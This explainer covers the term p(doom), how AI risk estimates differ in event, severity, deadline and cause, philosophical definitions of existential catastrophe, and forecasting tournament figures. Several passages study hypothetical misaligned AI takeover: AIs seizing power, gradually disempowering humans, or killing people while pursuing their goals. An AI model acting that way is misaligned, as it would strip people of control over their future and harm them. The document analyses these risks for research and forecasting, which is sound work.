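# Splitting AI doom estimates by outcome, severity and time horizon

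## What a p(doom) figure says and what it leaves out

P(doom) is an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) leads to a disastrous outcome. AI researchers, executives, journalists and forecasters state it as a percentage, and published figures run from below 0.01% to above 99%. They often don't define the disaster or set a deadline for it, so two people who give the same number may have different futures in mind.

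The term reached a mass audience in September 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), backed him. He wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI developers think their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps in the next few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes all three statements. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views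 within about a day, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

The deadlines in the posts differ, though many readers took them as one warning. The end of the decade falls around 2030. Hubinger, the only one to attach a percentage, wrote of the "next decade," which runs to September 2036. Marks's "next few years" could be over before either date.

### Origin of the term

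The earliest known uses of "p(doom)" came from a sceptic, the programmer Tim Tyler, in comments on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, in 2009 and 2010. In the 2010 comment, Tyler argued that anyone curious about the number should not ask an organisation that raises money to save the world, since it has a reason to exaggerate. Tyler meant the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and other users voted the comment down. The term appears again in late 2021, when the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used it in a series of published dialogues with people at MIRI. Nobody seems to have established whether Shah took it from Tyler, heard it in conversation or coined it independently.

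Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, dislikes the term p(doom), though some people credited him with it. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which he complains that he had spent two decades telling people to stop the party habit of trading invented dates for the arrival of advanced AI. He thinks p(doom) now fills the same psychological role.

The term p(doom) came into wide use in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks, began warning the public about AI. Journalists then started asking technology executives for their p(doom), and in 2024 an Australian rock band named its record label after the term.

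### Subjective probability

A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly one person believes something. Someone with a p(doom) of 20% thinks doom is roughly as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of five. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* distinguishes this from a frequency, which would mean that doom had happened in a fifth of some set of past cases. It also clarifies that, although the word "doom" can suggest inevitability, the number is the chance that a catastrophe happens, whether or not it was inevitable.

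Forecasters normally check probability estimates against many events. If someone gives 20% to each of a hundred events, about twenty should occur. They can't check an estimate of human extinction this way, because extinction has never happened and nobody would be left to score the forecast. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) describes how Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, deals with vague experts: he ties each forecast to an objective measure, sets a deadline and waits. Harford observes that waiting does not work well when the forecast is the death of all humans.

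Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). That autumn Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed Hinton's 10% to 20% as "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk without predicting anything specific, and that nobody would get on a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). That is a reasonable defence of a rough number. A guess can be too rough to separate 10% from 20% and still be good enough to rule out one in a million, which matters more when deciding whether to get on the bus.

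A person can also hold two such numbers. In a June 2024 Q&A with METR, a group that tests AI systems, Hinton put his independent impression above 50%. His 10% to 20% estimate took other people's views into account. Most quoted figures aren't labeled as one kind or the other.

### The parts of a complete statement

Tetlock's two demands cover the event and the deadline. A statement about AI risk must also specify the severity, the cause and any actions it assumes before two readers can be sure they understand it the same way. Few public statements come close to specifying all five. This invented example does so: "There is a 10% probability that AI systems their developers can no longer control will kill every human being by the end of 2036, if companies and governments carry on much as they do now."

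Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. A listener who hears only the percentage cannot tell which of these events the speaker means.

Severity is how much death or damage an event must involve to count. The threshold is clear if the event must kill all humans, but unclear if the estimate refers to a "catastrophe" or uses Marks's phrase about outcomes similar to extinction. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, finds the phrase grimly funny and asks what could be similarly bad. Serious answers include a future in which people survive under the permanent rule of machines. Each answer adds a different set of futures to those counted, which changes the probability.

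Deadlines vary more than casual use of the term suggests. The podcaster Lex Fridman apparently counts any time in the indefinite future, according to a footnote in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024). Other people mean the next five to ten years, the next century or two, or a short period after the arrival of superintelligence, which has no calendar date. A speaker's own deadline can also move. According to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that he used to place the danger 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten years or less. His percentage has hardly changed over the same period, so an old quotation of it can look current even though its time frame is out of date.

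Estimates of AI doom can cover different causes. King notes that many people stretch p(doom) to include nuclear war and climate change. Even estimates limited to AI can cover both people using powerful systems as weapons and systems escaping human control. Hinton worries about both. Even without a malicious user, a system could form intermediate goals while pursuing the goal people gave it, and it "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", as the headline of *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) puts it.

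Benthall gives the example of a lethal virus designed with the help of AI. The direct hazard is the virus, and if such a virus is feasible, somebody might have designed it without AI a few years later. Benthall concludes that people who fear this outcome should worry at least as much about public health as about AI. One can accept the observation without the conclusion, since bringing a disaster forward, or putting it within reach of many more people, is a way of causing it. Still, forecasters have to decide whether the case counts toward p(doom), and two forecasters with identical beliefs about the world could decide differently and report different numbers.

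The last part of a p(doom) figure is what the speaker assumes people will do. Hubinger's post stated no such condition. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, added that the danger exists "without proper safeguards" and changed "more than 10%" to 10%. The added condition changes the claim, because if safeguards help and companies might adopt them, the probability without safeguards must be higher than the overall probability. A survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which Scribner charts, avoids this confusion by stating its condition. Its experts estimated the likelihood of catastrophic harm from 2025 to 2030 on the current business path, separately for each source of harm. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities, and the lowest was 12.8%, for false information.

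Conditions also attach to the technology. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gives roughly a 50% chance that superintelligent AI kills all humans, according to a summary of his TIME essay in *Media Monitor* (2026). The figure applies if somebody builds superintelligence. To turn it into an overall probability, one needs the chance that this happens by some date. Writing S for "somebody builds superintelligence by then", the rule is:

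P(doom) = P(doom if S) × P(S) + P(doom if not S) × P(not S)

If the first term is 50% and the chance of S is 60%, a number used only for illustration, the first product is 30%. Any risk from weaker AI is added to that. Someone who agreed completely with Irving about how dangerous superintelligence is, but gave S only a 10% chance, would get 5% from the same product.

Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that September, made his forecast conditional on what people do. In a post that Axios quotes, he wrote that if people create superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die". Yudkowsky would drop the percentage altogether and ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

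### Five public figures, part by part

The table below splits five people's widely circulated estimates into these parts. A cell is empty where neither the speaker's quoted words nor the named report gives that part. "Cause" means the kind of AI, or the route, that leads to the event.

Hubinger's entry combines his post with his remark, in Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, that present models carry a low risk and the danger comes from later systems that can improve themselves. Hinton's three rows come from The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024), an April 2025 interview quoted by Fortune, and the BBC interview of September 2026. Elon Musk heads SpaceX and Tesla, Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who works on AI safety.

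| Speaker and date | Basis | Figure | Event | Severity | Deadline | Cause | Actions assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Own post, in Axios | More than 10% | AI kills people | "All humans" | "Within the next decade" | Future self-improving AI | |
| Hinton, December 2024 | Report in The Guardian | 10% to 20% | Extinction | Everyone | Three decades | | |
| Hinton, April 2025 | Own words, in Fortune | 10% to 20% | AI systems "take over" | | | AI "much smarter than us" | |
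| Hinton, September 2026 | Own words, in Harford; question, in 凤凰网 | 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI kills people | All humans | Ten years | Routes include cyberattacks and a lethal virus | |
| Musk, undated | Paraphrase, in Scribner | About 20% | | | | | |
| Amodei, September 2025 | Own words, in Axios | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | | | | |
| Yampolskiy, undated | Paraphrase, in Scribner | 99.99% | | | | | |

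The last column is empty because in these statements none of the five tied their number to what governments or companies do, although several of them campaign for particular policies.

Some of the filled cells have thin support. The Guardian put only the percentages in quotation marks and described the extinction and the three decades in its own words. In the BBC interview, the event and the deadline came from the presenter, who put to Hinton the claim that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. Hinton answered that 10% seemed fair, that 1% would be silly and that nobody knows how to make the estimate. 凤凰网 credited the more-than-10% claim to Coxon, though the number was Hubinger's.

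Musk's cells are empty for a similar reason. The closest thing to a specific event comes from Hinton, who said in April 2025 that he was "in the unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk" about the chance of a takeover. That is evidence of what Hinton believes Musk thinks. Amodei's own words are on record, but they don't specify the event. "Really, really badly" could describe everybody dying, a dictator taking charge or a ruined economy. Scribner gives his range elsewhere as 10% to 25% for "a catastrophic outcome", a phrase that is no more specific.

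Hinton's entries for December 2024 and April 2025 both give 10% to 20%, but for different events. The 2024 figure is for AI causing human extinction within three decades, while the 2025 figure is for AI taking control, at any time and whether or not people survive. If AI systems seized control in 2040 and left people alive, only the 2025 figure would count it. The same goes for a takeover in 2070 that ended in extinction, because the three decades would have run out. If a terrorist group used AI to make a virus that killed everyone in 2035, with no AI in control, only the 2024 figure would count it. Hinton may well believe both numbers, given how rough he says they are. But if AI could cause extinction only by taking over, two equal figures read literally would mean that a takeover, if it happens at all, almost always kills everyone by 2054, which is a much stronger claim than either statement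 on its own.

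## The outcomes that people call doom

Most people who give a p(doom) mean one of five outcomes. Extinction means no humans remain alive. In an AI takeover, AI systems that do not share human values come to govern the world, whether or not people survive. Permanent disempowerment means humans survive but lose control of their future for good. An existential catastrophe permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, with or without extinction. The loss of most future value, the broadest of the five, covers any future that turns out far worse than it could have been, even if nothing dramatic goes wrong.

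An observer could in principle check whether AI systems run the world. Whether an existential catastrophe has happened also depends on how good the future would otherwise have been, and people with different ethical views disagree about that.

### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in this sense in 2002, according to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an explainer from Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies such risks. Bostrom's paper sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how severe the harm is. He called a harm terminal if it kills its victims or cripples them so badly that they can never live the kind of life they aspire to. For one person, death, permanent severe brain damage and a life sentence in prison are all terminal. An existential risk is a terminal risk for the whole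 world, meaning that the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Humanity, like the prisoner, could stay alive and still lose the future it aspires to, so Bostrom grouped some futures full of living people with extinction.

His 2013 wording refers to potential "for desirable future development". The word "desirable" means that a civilisation can grow enormously and still fail if little of what it does is worthwhile. The 2002 paper had already named such futures. In a "shriek", an advanced civilisation realises only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", it slowly and irrevocably loses the things people value.

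The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, shortened the definition to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He points out that Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for millions of generations. A disaster that killed most people but let the survivors rebuild within a few centuries would leave nearly all of that time ahead, so he excludes new dark ages, however terrible, if humanity could recover from them. His definition covers extinction, the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia, which he describes as "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form".

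Ord deliberately leaves the threshold for an existential catastrophe vague. In passages that Convergence Analysis quotes, he writes that an outcome can count if very little of humanity's potential remains, even if there is a remote chance of recovery. He also accepts that such a catastrophe might not look like one. If humanity could do far better than it does today, freezing the world in its present state would qualify. Ord compares this to parents who decide not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but the long-term result may be catastrophic.

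### Greaves's four approaches

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves compares four ways to define existential catastrophe precisely, starting with extinction. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, so only premature extinction should count. Humans might also evolve into another species or move to other planets, and neither change would necessarily be bad. Greaves therefore refines the definition to the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". This still leaves out cases that worry researchers just as much, such as a nuclear war that permanently reduces the survivors to subsistence, or a permanent world dictatorship.

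To include them, Greaves uses premature extinction as a yardstick and counts any event that is about as bad or worse. In one version, an event is an existential catastrophe if it actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. This version is hard to apply because people living through a dictatorship can't be sure it will last, so they can't be sure whether the catastrophe has happened. It could also count helping a stranger across the road as an existential catastrophe. The help slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later a descendant of one of those children might set up a permanent dictatorship. Greaves finds this result strange, though not necessarily wrong.

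Her third approach replaces actual value with expected value, the average of the values of all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. In simplified notation, an event is an existential catastrophe if:

E(before) − E(after) > α × [E(before) − E(extinction)]

E(before) is the expected value of the future without assuming that the event happens, and E(after) is its expected value if the event happens. E(extinction) is its expected value if humanity dies out at once and painlessly. The loss from the event must exceed a fraction α of the loss from extinction. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

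One of her examples is a world dictatorship that people have only a 1% chance of ever overthrowing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the future was worth 100 units before the dictatorship and would be worth 100 again if people escaped, but would be worth zero, the same as extinction, if the dictatorship lasted. The dictatorship cuts the future's expected value from 100 to 1, so it is an existential catastrophe even if people later escape. Judged by the value actually lost, it would not be one if people escaped.

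The choice matters more when escape is more likely. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability to a dictatorship that people would have a 30% chance of overthrowing. If only actual losses count, the probability of existential catastrophe from this source is 10% × 70%, or 7%. If expected losses count, the dictatorship would bring an expected loss of 70 of the 100 units. The same beliefs then give a probability of 10% if α is 50%, because the dictatorship always qualifies, and zero if α is 90%, because it never does.

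Expected value has its own problem because it depends on what people know. In a case Greaves calls "secret lock-in", a dictatorship uses AI to make itself impossible to overthrow, and only its inner circle knows. Years later everyone finds out. If people update their probabilities on the news, their expected value for the future falls sharply, which makes the discovery an existential catastrophe. Greaves would rather give that label to the dictatorship's rise. She therefore uses counterfactual imaging, which changes probabilities according to what an event would cause, not what it would reveal. Learning about the lock-in doesn't cause it, so the discovery no longer counts as an existential catastrophe.

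The fourth approach, which Bostrom and Ord use, is the loss of potential. Greaves considers three meanings of "potential". If it means the best future that remains possible, almost nothing can reduce it, since even the dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape leaves that future possible. If it means the value humanity could expect by acting as well as it can, the definition leaves out many of the cases that matter, because dictatorships are frightening precisely when people can't be expected to act well. The remaining meaning is expected value, so she concludes that a workable definition based on potential is the same as her third approach.

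Greaves also requires the loss to be permanent. Her preferred definition is an event that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. This excludes a hypothetical case in which a sadist creates so many tortured people this century that their suffering outweighs everything good after 2200, even though life then returns to normal. She considers the case unrealistic and thinks it is reasonable to exclude it.

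### How the outcomes overlap

If every case of outcome A is also a case of outcome B, then A cannot be more probable than B. The probability of B is the sum of two parts that don't overlap:

P(B) = P(A) + P(B without A)

If every extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, extinction cannot be more likely than existential catastrophe. Someone who gives extinction an 8% chance must therefore give existential catastrophe at least 8%. This rule applies only when both estimates use the same deadline, causes and assumptions about what people do. For example, a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 is consistent with a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2040, because the deadlines differ.

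No such rule ranks takeover and extinction, the events in Hinton's two estimates, because either can happen without the other. To find the probability that at least one of the two happens, a forecaster has to subtract the overlap:

P(extinction or takeover) = P(extinction) + P(takeover) − P(both)

Suppose somebody puts the chance of an AI takeover at 20%, thinks a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction, and adds a 1% chance that AI causes extinction without a takeover. The chance of both takeover and extinction is then 5%, and the total chance of extinction is 6%. The chance of at least one of the two is 20% + 6% − 5%, or 21%. Adding the 20% and 6% would give 26%, which counts the 5% overlap twice.

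Permanent disempowerment requires survivors, so it cannot overlap with extinction, and the two probabilities can be added. An AI takeover need not result in either, because people might regain control. An existential catastrophe can also happen without an AI takeover, for example if humans establish a permanent dictatorship.

Mass death and existential catastrophe overlap, but either can happen without the other. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* explains that a disaster can kill a large share of humanity without ending its prospects. Some existential catastrophes involve no jump in deaths. One of Ord's examples is a world that permanently adopts a single fundamentalist religion, perhaps with most people's approval. The same explainer also distinguishes suffering catastrophes, which involve suffering on an astronomical scale. These can follow human extinction,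 for instance if an AI runs huge numbers of simulations containing conscious beings. They can also occur in a future that goes well overall.

Forecasters who want their figures to add to 100% need a partition, a list of outcomes that covers every case without overlap. They can build one by asking whether humans survive and whether most of the future's possible value is achieved. This gives four outcomes, including one where humans survive but most of the value is lost and one where humans disappear but most of it is achieved. Forecasters who give only a probability of extinction don't distinguish between good and poor futures without humans, while a probability of lost value alone leaves out whether humans survive.

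### Hard cases

Suppose an AI kills almost everyone but keeps a few thousand people alive on a space station. Humans would not literally be extinct, though some forecasting questions would count this as extinction because they set a population cutoff. A LessWrong contributor has described meeting people who put their p(doom) at about zero because they think AI might kill 99.999% of humanity but keep the rest, about 80,000 people, for science or for trade with aliens. Any definition of existential catastrophe would probably include this outcome.

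An AI that takes over might have reasons to spare a few people. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of the people alive on average. He assumes that AIs with complete power and no reason to protect humans would kill them as a by-product of industrial growth, perhaps by boiling the oceans. But protecting humans would probably delay that growth by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. A slight preference for keeping humans alive, or an offer from some other powerful being that cares about them, might therefore be enough for the AIs to spare them.

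Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance of such a slight motive and a 20% chance that it would fail to protect people, for instance because competition between AIs left no room for delay. The chance that a slight motive exists and protects people is therefore 85% × 80%, or roughly 70%. After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want rapid growth, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people and about 5% for killing during the takeover, for a total of roughly 25%. He says these are guesses, and small changes to them would change the result considerably. Under his unusual definition of extinction, everyone must die within 300 years of the takeover and because of it, and people who agree to have their minds copied into computers count as alive.

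In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin argues that humans would fight back, so he expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. He gives a single estimate of 29% that covers both extinction and a future in which an AI keeps a tiny fraction of humanity in zoo-like conditions. This grouping is sensible for most purposes, but it means the 29% is not an estimate of literal extinction alone.

Gradual disempowerment may involve no attack and no single moment when humans lose. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does most of the work, companies no longer need workers, households lose the wages that give them influence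 as customers, and governments can fund themselves by taxing AI profits instead of relying on their citizens' labour. Each loss makes it harder for people to resist the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing politics and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher version of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer, but AI systems direct a growing share of the economy towards ends unrelated to humans. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford basic necessities, and extinction could follow. Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards what it wants.

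Whether gradual disempowerment counts as an AI takeover depends on the definition. Redwood Research's definition requires AIs to seize effectively all power, and it excludes power they gain by trading with humans and largely keeping their side of the deal. Much of gradual disempowerment would happen through such trades. Under the broader definition, it becomes a takeover once AI systems that don't share human values govern the world, however they got there. Gradual disempowerment is also hard to date. Ord dates catastrophes with delayed effects to the point of no return, which could pass decades before anybody noticed.

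The gradual scenarios also have critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines two of them, including Kulveit and colleagues', and finds that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Someone who doubts that assumption can agree that gradual disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe and still give it a low probability.

Suppose an AI takes control without bloodshed, makes everybody healthier and richer, and permanently stops humans from settling space. This is a takeover and permanent disempowerment, but many people would be reluctant to call it doom because they compare the future with the present, and this future is better. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions instead use what humanity could have achieved as the baseline, and by that standard the loss may be almost total. Greaves has some sympathy for the complaint that "existential" is a poor word for losses that don't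 threaten anyone's existence, but she keeps it for continuity.

Bostrom's own definition also allows a reply, because it refers to intelligent life that began on Earth, which would include AI systems. If they used the rest of the universe well, most of its value would not be lost. An AI that cared enough about humans to leave them a comfortable planet might well have other decent values. A forecaster using this definition therefore has to consider what the AIs do elsewhere as well as how they treat people.

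The same issue decides the last case, in which conscious machines replace humanity. Humans are literally extinct in this case, but Greaves argues that, from an impartial point of view, this need not be a catastrophe if the successors are intelligent and sentient. In a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Ord writes that his focus on humanity is not meant to exclude the value of successors to Homo sapiens. Yet one of his examples of a dystopia is a world in which people replace themselves with machines incapable of feeling, without realising how much less valuable the machines are. That world could look the same from outside as one populated by conscious machines, yet differ completely in value. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that even the date of extinction depends on what "humanity" means, which depends in turn on what people value about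 humans.

This is why extinction usually, but not always, counts as an existential catastrophe. A forecaster who expects flourishing digital successors to replace humans could coherently give extinction a higher probability than existential catastrophe. But how humans disappear still matters. If the machines killed everyone, the victims would lose their lives whatever happened afterwards, and most people alive today will think it perverse to define doom in a way that excludes this.

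The table below shows how the cases come out under four of the definitions.

| Case | Extinction | AI takeover | Permanent disempowerment | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI keeps a few thousand humans alive | No, unless a population cutoff applies | Yes | Yes, if they never regain control | Yes, unless the AIs create enough value themselves |
| Gradual disempowerment without violence | No, though it could follow | Depends whether AIs must seize power | Yes, if irreversible | Yes, according to Kulveit and colleagues |
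| Comfortable lives under permanent AI control | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on the value lost and on what the AIs do |
| Conscious machines replace all humans | Yes, if only biological humans count | Yes, if the machines govern without sharing human values | No, because no humans survive | Not if the machines' lives are valuable enough |

### How ethics changes the classification

A total utilitarian judges a future by adding up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. Suppose an AI confines humanity to Earth, where 10 trillion people live happily over the ages. Without the AI, 10 quadrillion equally happy people would have spread through the galaxy. To the total utilitarian, 99.9% of the value is missing, so the confinement is an existential catastrophe almost as bad as immediate extinction. Someone who gives little weight to merely possible people sees almost no loss, because the missing people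 never exist and so nobody is worse off.

In a LessWrong post, Nathan Barnard proposed dropping the term p(doom). He argued that it lumps together the death of everyone and a future in which everybody born has a very good life, but which captures only a tiny fraction of the value a total utilitarian hopes for. These two outcomes probably call for different precautions. Barnard also thinks that people with other ethical views can reasonably worry more about a permanent totalitarian regime or vast suffering than about failing to create an astronomical number of happy people.

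How much worse extinction is than mass death also depends on one's ethical views. If only the people alive at the time matter, and their lives matter equally, a disaster that kills 99% of people and is followed by a full recovery is 99% as bad as one that kills everyone. A total utilitarian who expects a long future would consider the first disaster far less bad than the second, because the recovery saves nearly everything at stake.

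People who care much more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness may doubt that early extinction would be bad. Some people doubt it because of the harm humans do to animals. Greaves's yardstick identifies catastrophes by comparing them with extinction, so it does not work for either group. On a strongly suffering-focused view, any future that does not nearly eliminate suffering may count as an existential catastrophe. Two people could therefore agree on the probability of every possible future and still disagree about the probability of existential catastrophe.

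*Existential risk is badly named* therefore suggests splitting the category into extinction risks and "stagnation risks", which threaten humanity's potential without killing everyone. Most ethical views give people a reason to prevent extinction, but how much priority to give to preventing stagnation depends much more on which view one holds. Researchers who study extinction in its own right already separate the concepts, as ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) does in *Extinction of the human species*.

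### What people count in practice

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on LessWrong, gives separate estimates for extinction and for the loss of "cosmic wealth", his term for the resources of the galaxies that humanity could otherwise reach. He puts extinction at 20% to 40% and considers the loss of cosmic wealth very likely. His standard example is an AI that leaves humanity the Solar System and keeps the billions of other reachable galaxies. Nesov thinks this fits Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, though many people wouldn't call it doom. Someone whose p(doom) of 20% covers only extinction can therefore also put existential catastrophe at 90% to 98%. A listener who hears only the 20% may wrongly assume that the speaker expects the other 80% to go well.

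Nesov proposes that speakers say whether they count permanent disempowerment as doom. A very high probability of extinction or a very low probability of existential catastrophe leaves little probability for permanent disempowerment. For estimates between those extremes, listeners have to ask whether the speaker included it.

An informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, asked users to pick the mildest scenario that they would still call doom. The 21-point scale ran from a suffering catastrophe to a future in which everyone's welfare rises dramatically but inequality grows. Extinction was near the worst end, and the middle point was an AI that takes control and kills perhaps 10% of humanity. The milder points included bloodless takeovers, including one in which the AI interferes little and human welfare rises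 rapidly.

Of the 21 people who answered, about 80% did not consider disempowerment to be doom. This is surprising on a forum where many readers know Bostrom's definition, though the sample is tiny and self-selected. Twelve people also estimated the chance of mass death if somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly what humans can). Their median was 15%, and the median for disempowerment without mass death was also 15%. Since most respondents didn't count disempowerment as doom, the poll's author took the median p(doom) to be 15%. Medians can't simply be added, but an individual who gave 15% to each outcome would have a p(doom) of 15% without disempowerment and 30% with it. One respondent put mass death at 15% and disempowerment without it at 60%, so their p(doom) would be 15% or 75%, depending on whether disempowerment counts.

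## Severity thresholds in deaths and damage

To make a question resolvable, forecasters usually replace "doom" with a severity threshold, such as a number of deaths, a share of the population or an amount of damage. People who disagree about whether a bloodless takeover counts as doom can still agree on whether a million people have died. But forecasters choose very different thresholds, and the choice can change a probability by a factor of 100.

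### Exceedance probability

An exceedance probability is the probability that harm is at least as large as a given threshold. If H is the harm done by the worst AI event before a deadline, and x is the threshold, it is written:

P(H ≥ x)

The probability of at least x deaths cannot rise as x rises, because any event that kills a million people has also killed a thousand. A forecaster who gives 5% to at least a thousand deaths and 8% to at least a million has made a mistake. On a graph of probability against the death threshold, one person's forecasts form a curve that falls or stays flat from left to right. A p(doom) tied to a number of deaths is a single point on that curve.

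Subtracting one point from another gives the probability that the worst event falls between two thresholds:

P(x ≤ H < y) = P(H ≥ x) − P(H ≥ y)

The LessWrong post *Probability of AI-caused disaster* compares two severity thresholds, using questions about AI malfunctions before 2032 on Metaculus, a forecasting website. At the time, Metaculus users gave an 80% chance to a malfunction that causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and 25% to one that causes at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. The difference, 55%, is the probability that a malfunction reaches the lower threshold but none reaches the higher one.

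### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The institute asked 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, about two thresholds for harm from AI. A catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humans within a five-year period. Extinction meant that AI killed everyone or reduced the population below 5,000. Participants debated in teams, gave written reasons and revised their forecasts.

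A catastrophe is defined by a death rate, more than 10% of people within five years, while extinction is defined by a population below 5,000. Extinction by 2100 would still have to include a catastrophe, because if just under 10% of people died in every five-year period from 2022 to 2100, and nobody was born, about a fifth of the population would be alive at the end.

The median superforecaster gave a probability of 0.01% to AI catastrophe and 0.0001% to AI extinction by 2030, according to the institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The table below compares the two thresholds by 2100. The figures for any cause come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The last column divides the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe. If both medians came from one person, the result would be that person's probability of extinction given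 a catastrophe.

| Group and cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Superforecasters, any cause | 9% | 1% | 11% |
| Experts, any cause | 20% | 6% | 30% |

The experts and superforecasters disagreed more about extinction than about catastrophe. The experts' median for a catastrophe from any cause was about twice the superforecasters', but their median for extinction was six times as high. For extinction caused by AI, the tournament's AI experts gave 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' figure. Much of the argument was therefore about how a disaster that had killed hundreds of millions could go on to kill nearly everyone. Teams that defended low numbers pointed out that uncontacted tribes alone number about ten thousand people, twice the cutoff for extinction, and that an AI would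 have little reason to hunt them down.

These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many of its superforecasters doubted that AI would become powerful this century.

### Wave 9 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute now asks similar questions more often. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel, known as LEAP, of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who answer a new survey each month. Wave 9 ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and the institute also put the questions to superforecasters and members of the public.

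The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts for a low threshold, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

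Another question used a threshold close to the tournament's. It defined a global catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period, or about 800 million people today. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe of this size by 2050.

These two answers are points on one curve of probability against deaths, with 62% at 50 deaths and 2% at 800 million. Between them, the threshold grows 16 million times and the probability falls by a factor of 31. Subtracting the probabilities gives a 60% chance that the worst AI event by 2050 lands between the two thresholds, a range that runs from a fatal infrastructure failure to a disaster that kills several hundred million people. The subtraction is approximate because the two medians may belong to different experts and the first point includes events that qualify through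 damage alone.

This survey could be reported as finding either that experts consider a major AI disaster more likely than not or that they give it a 2% chance.

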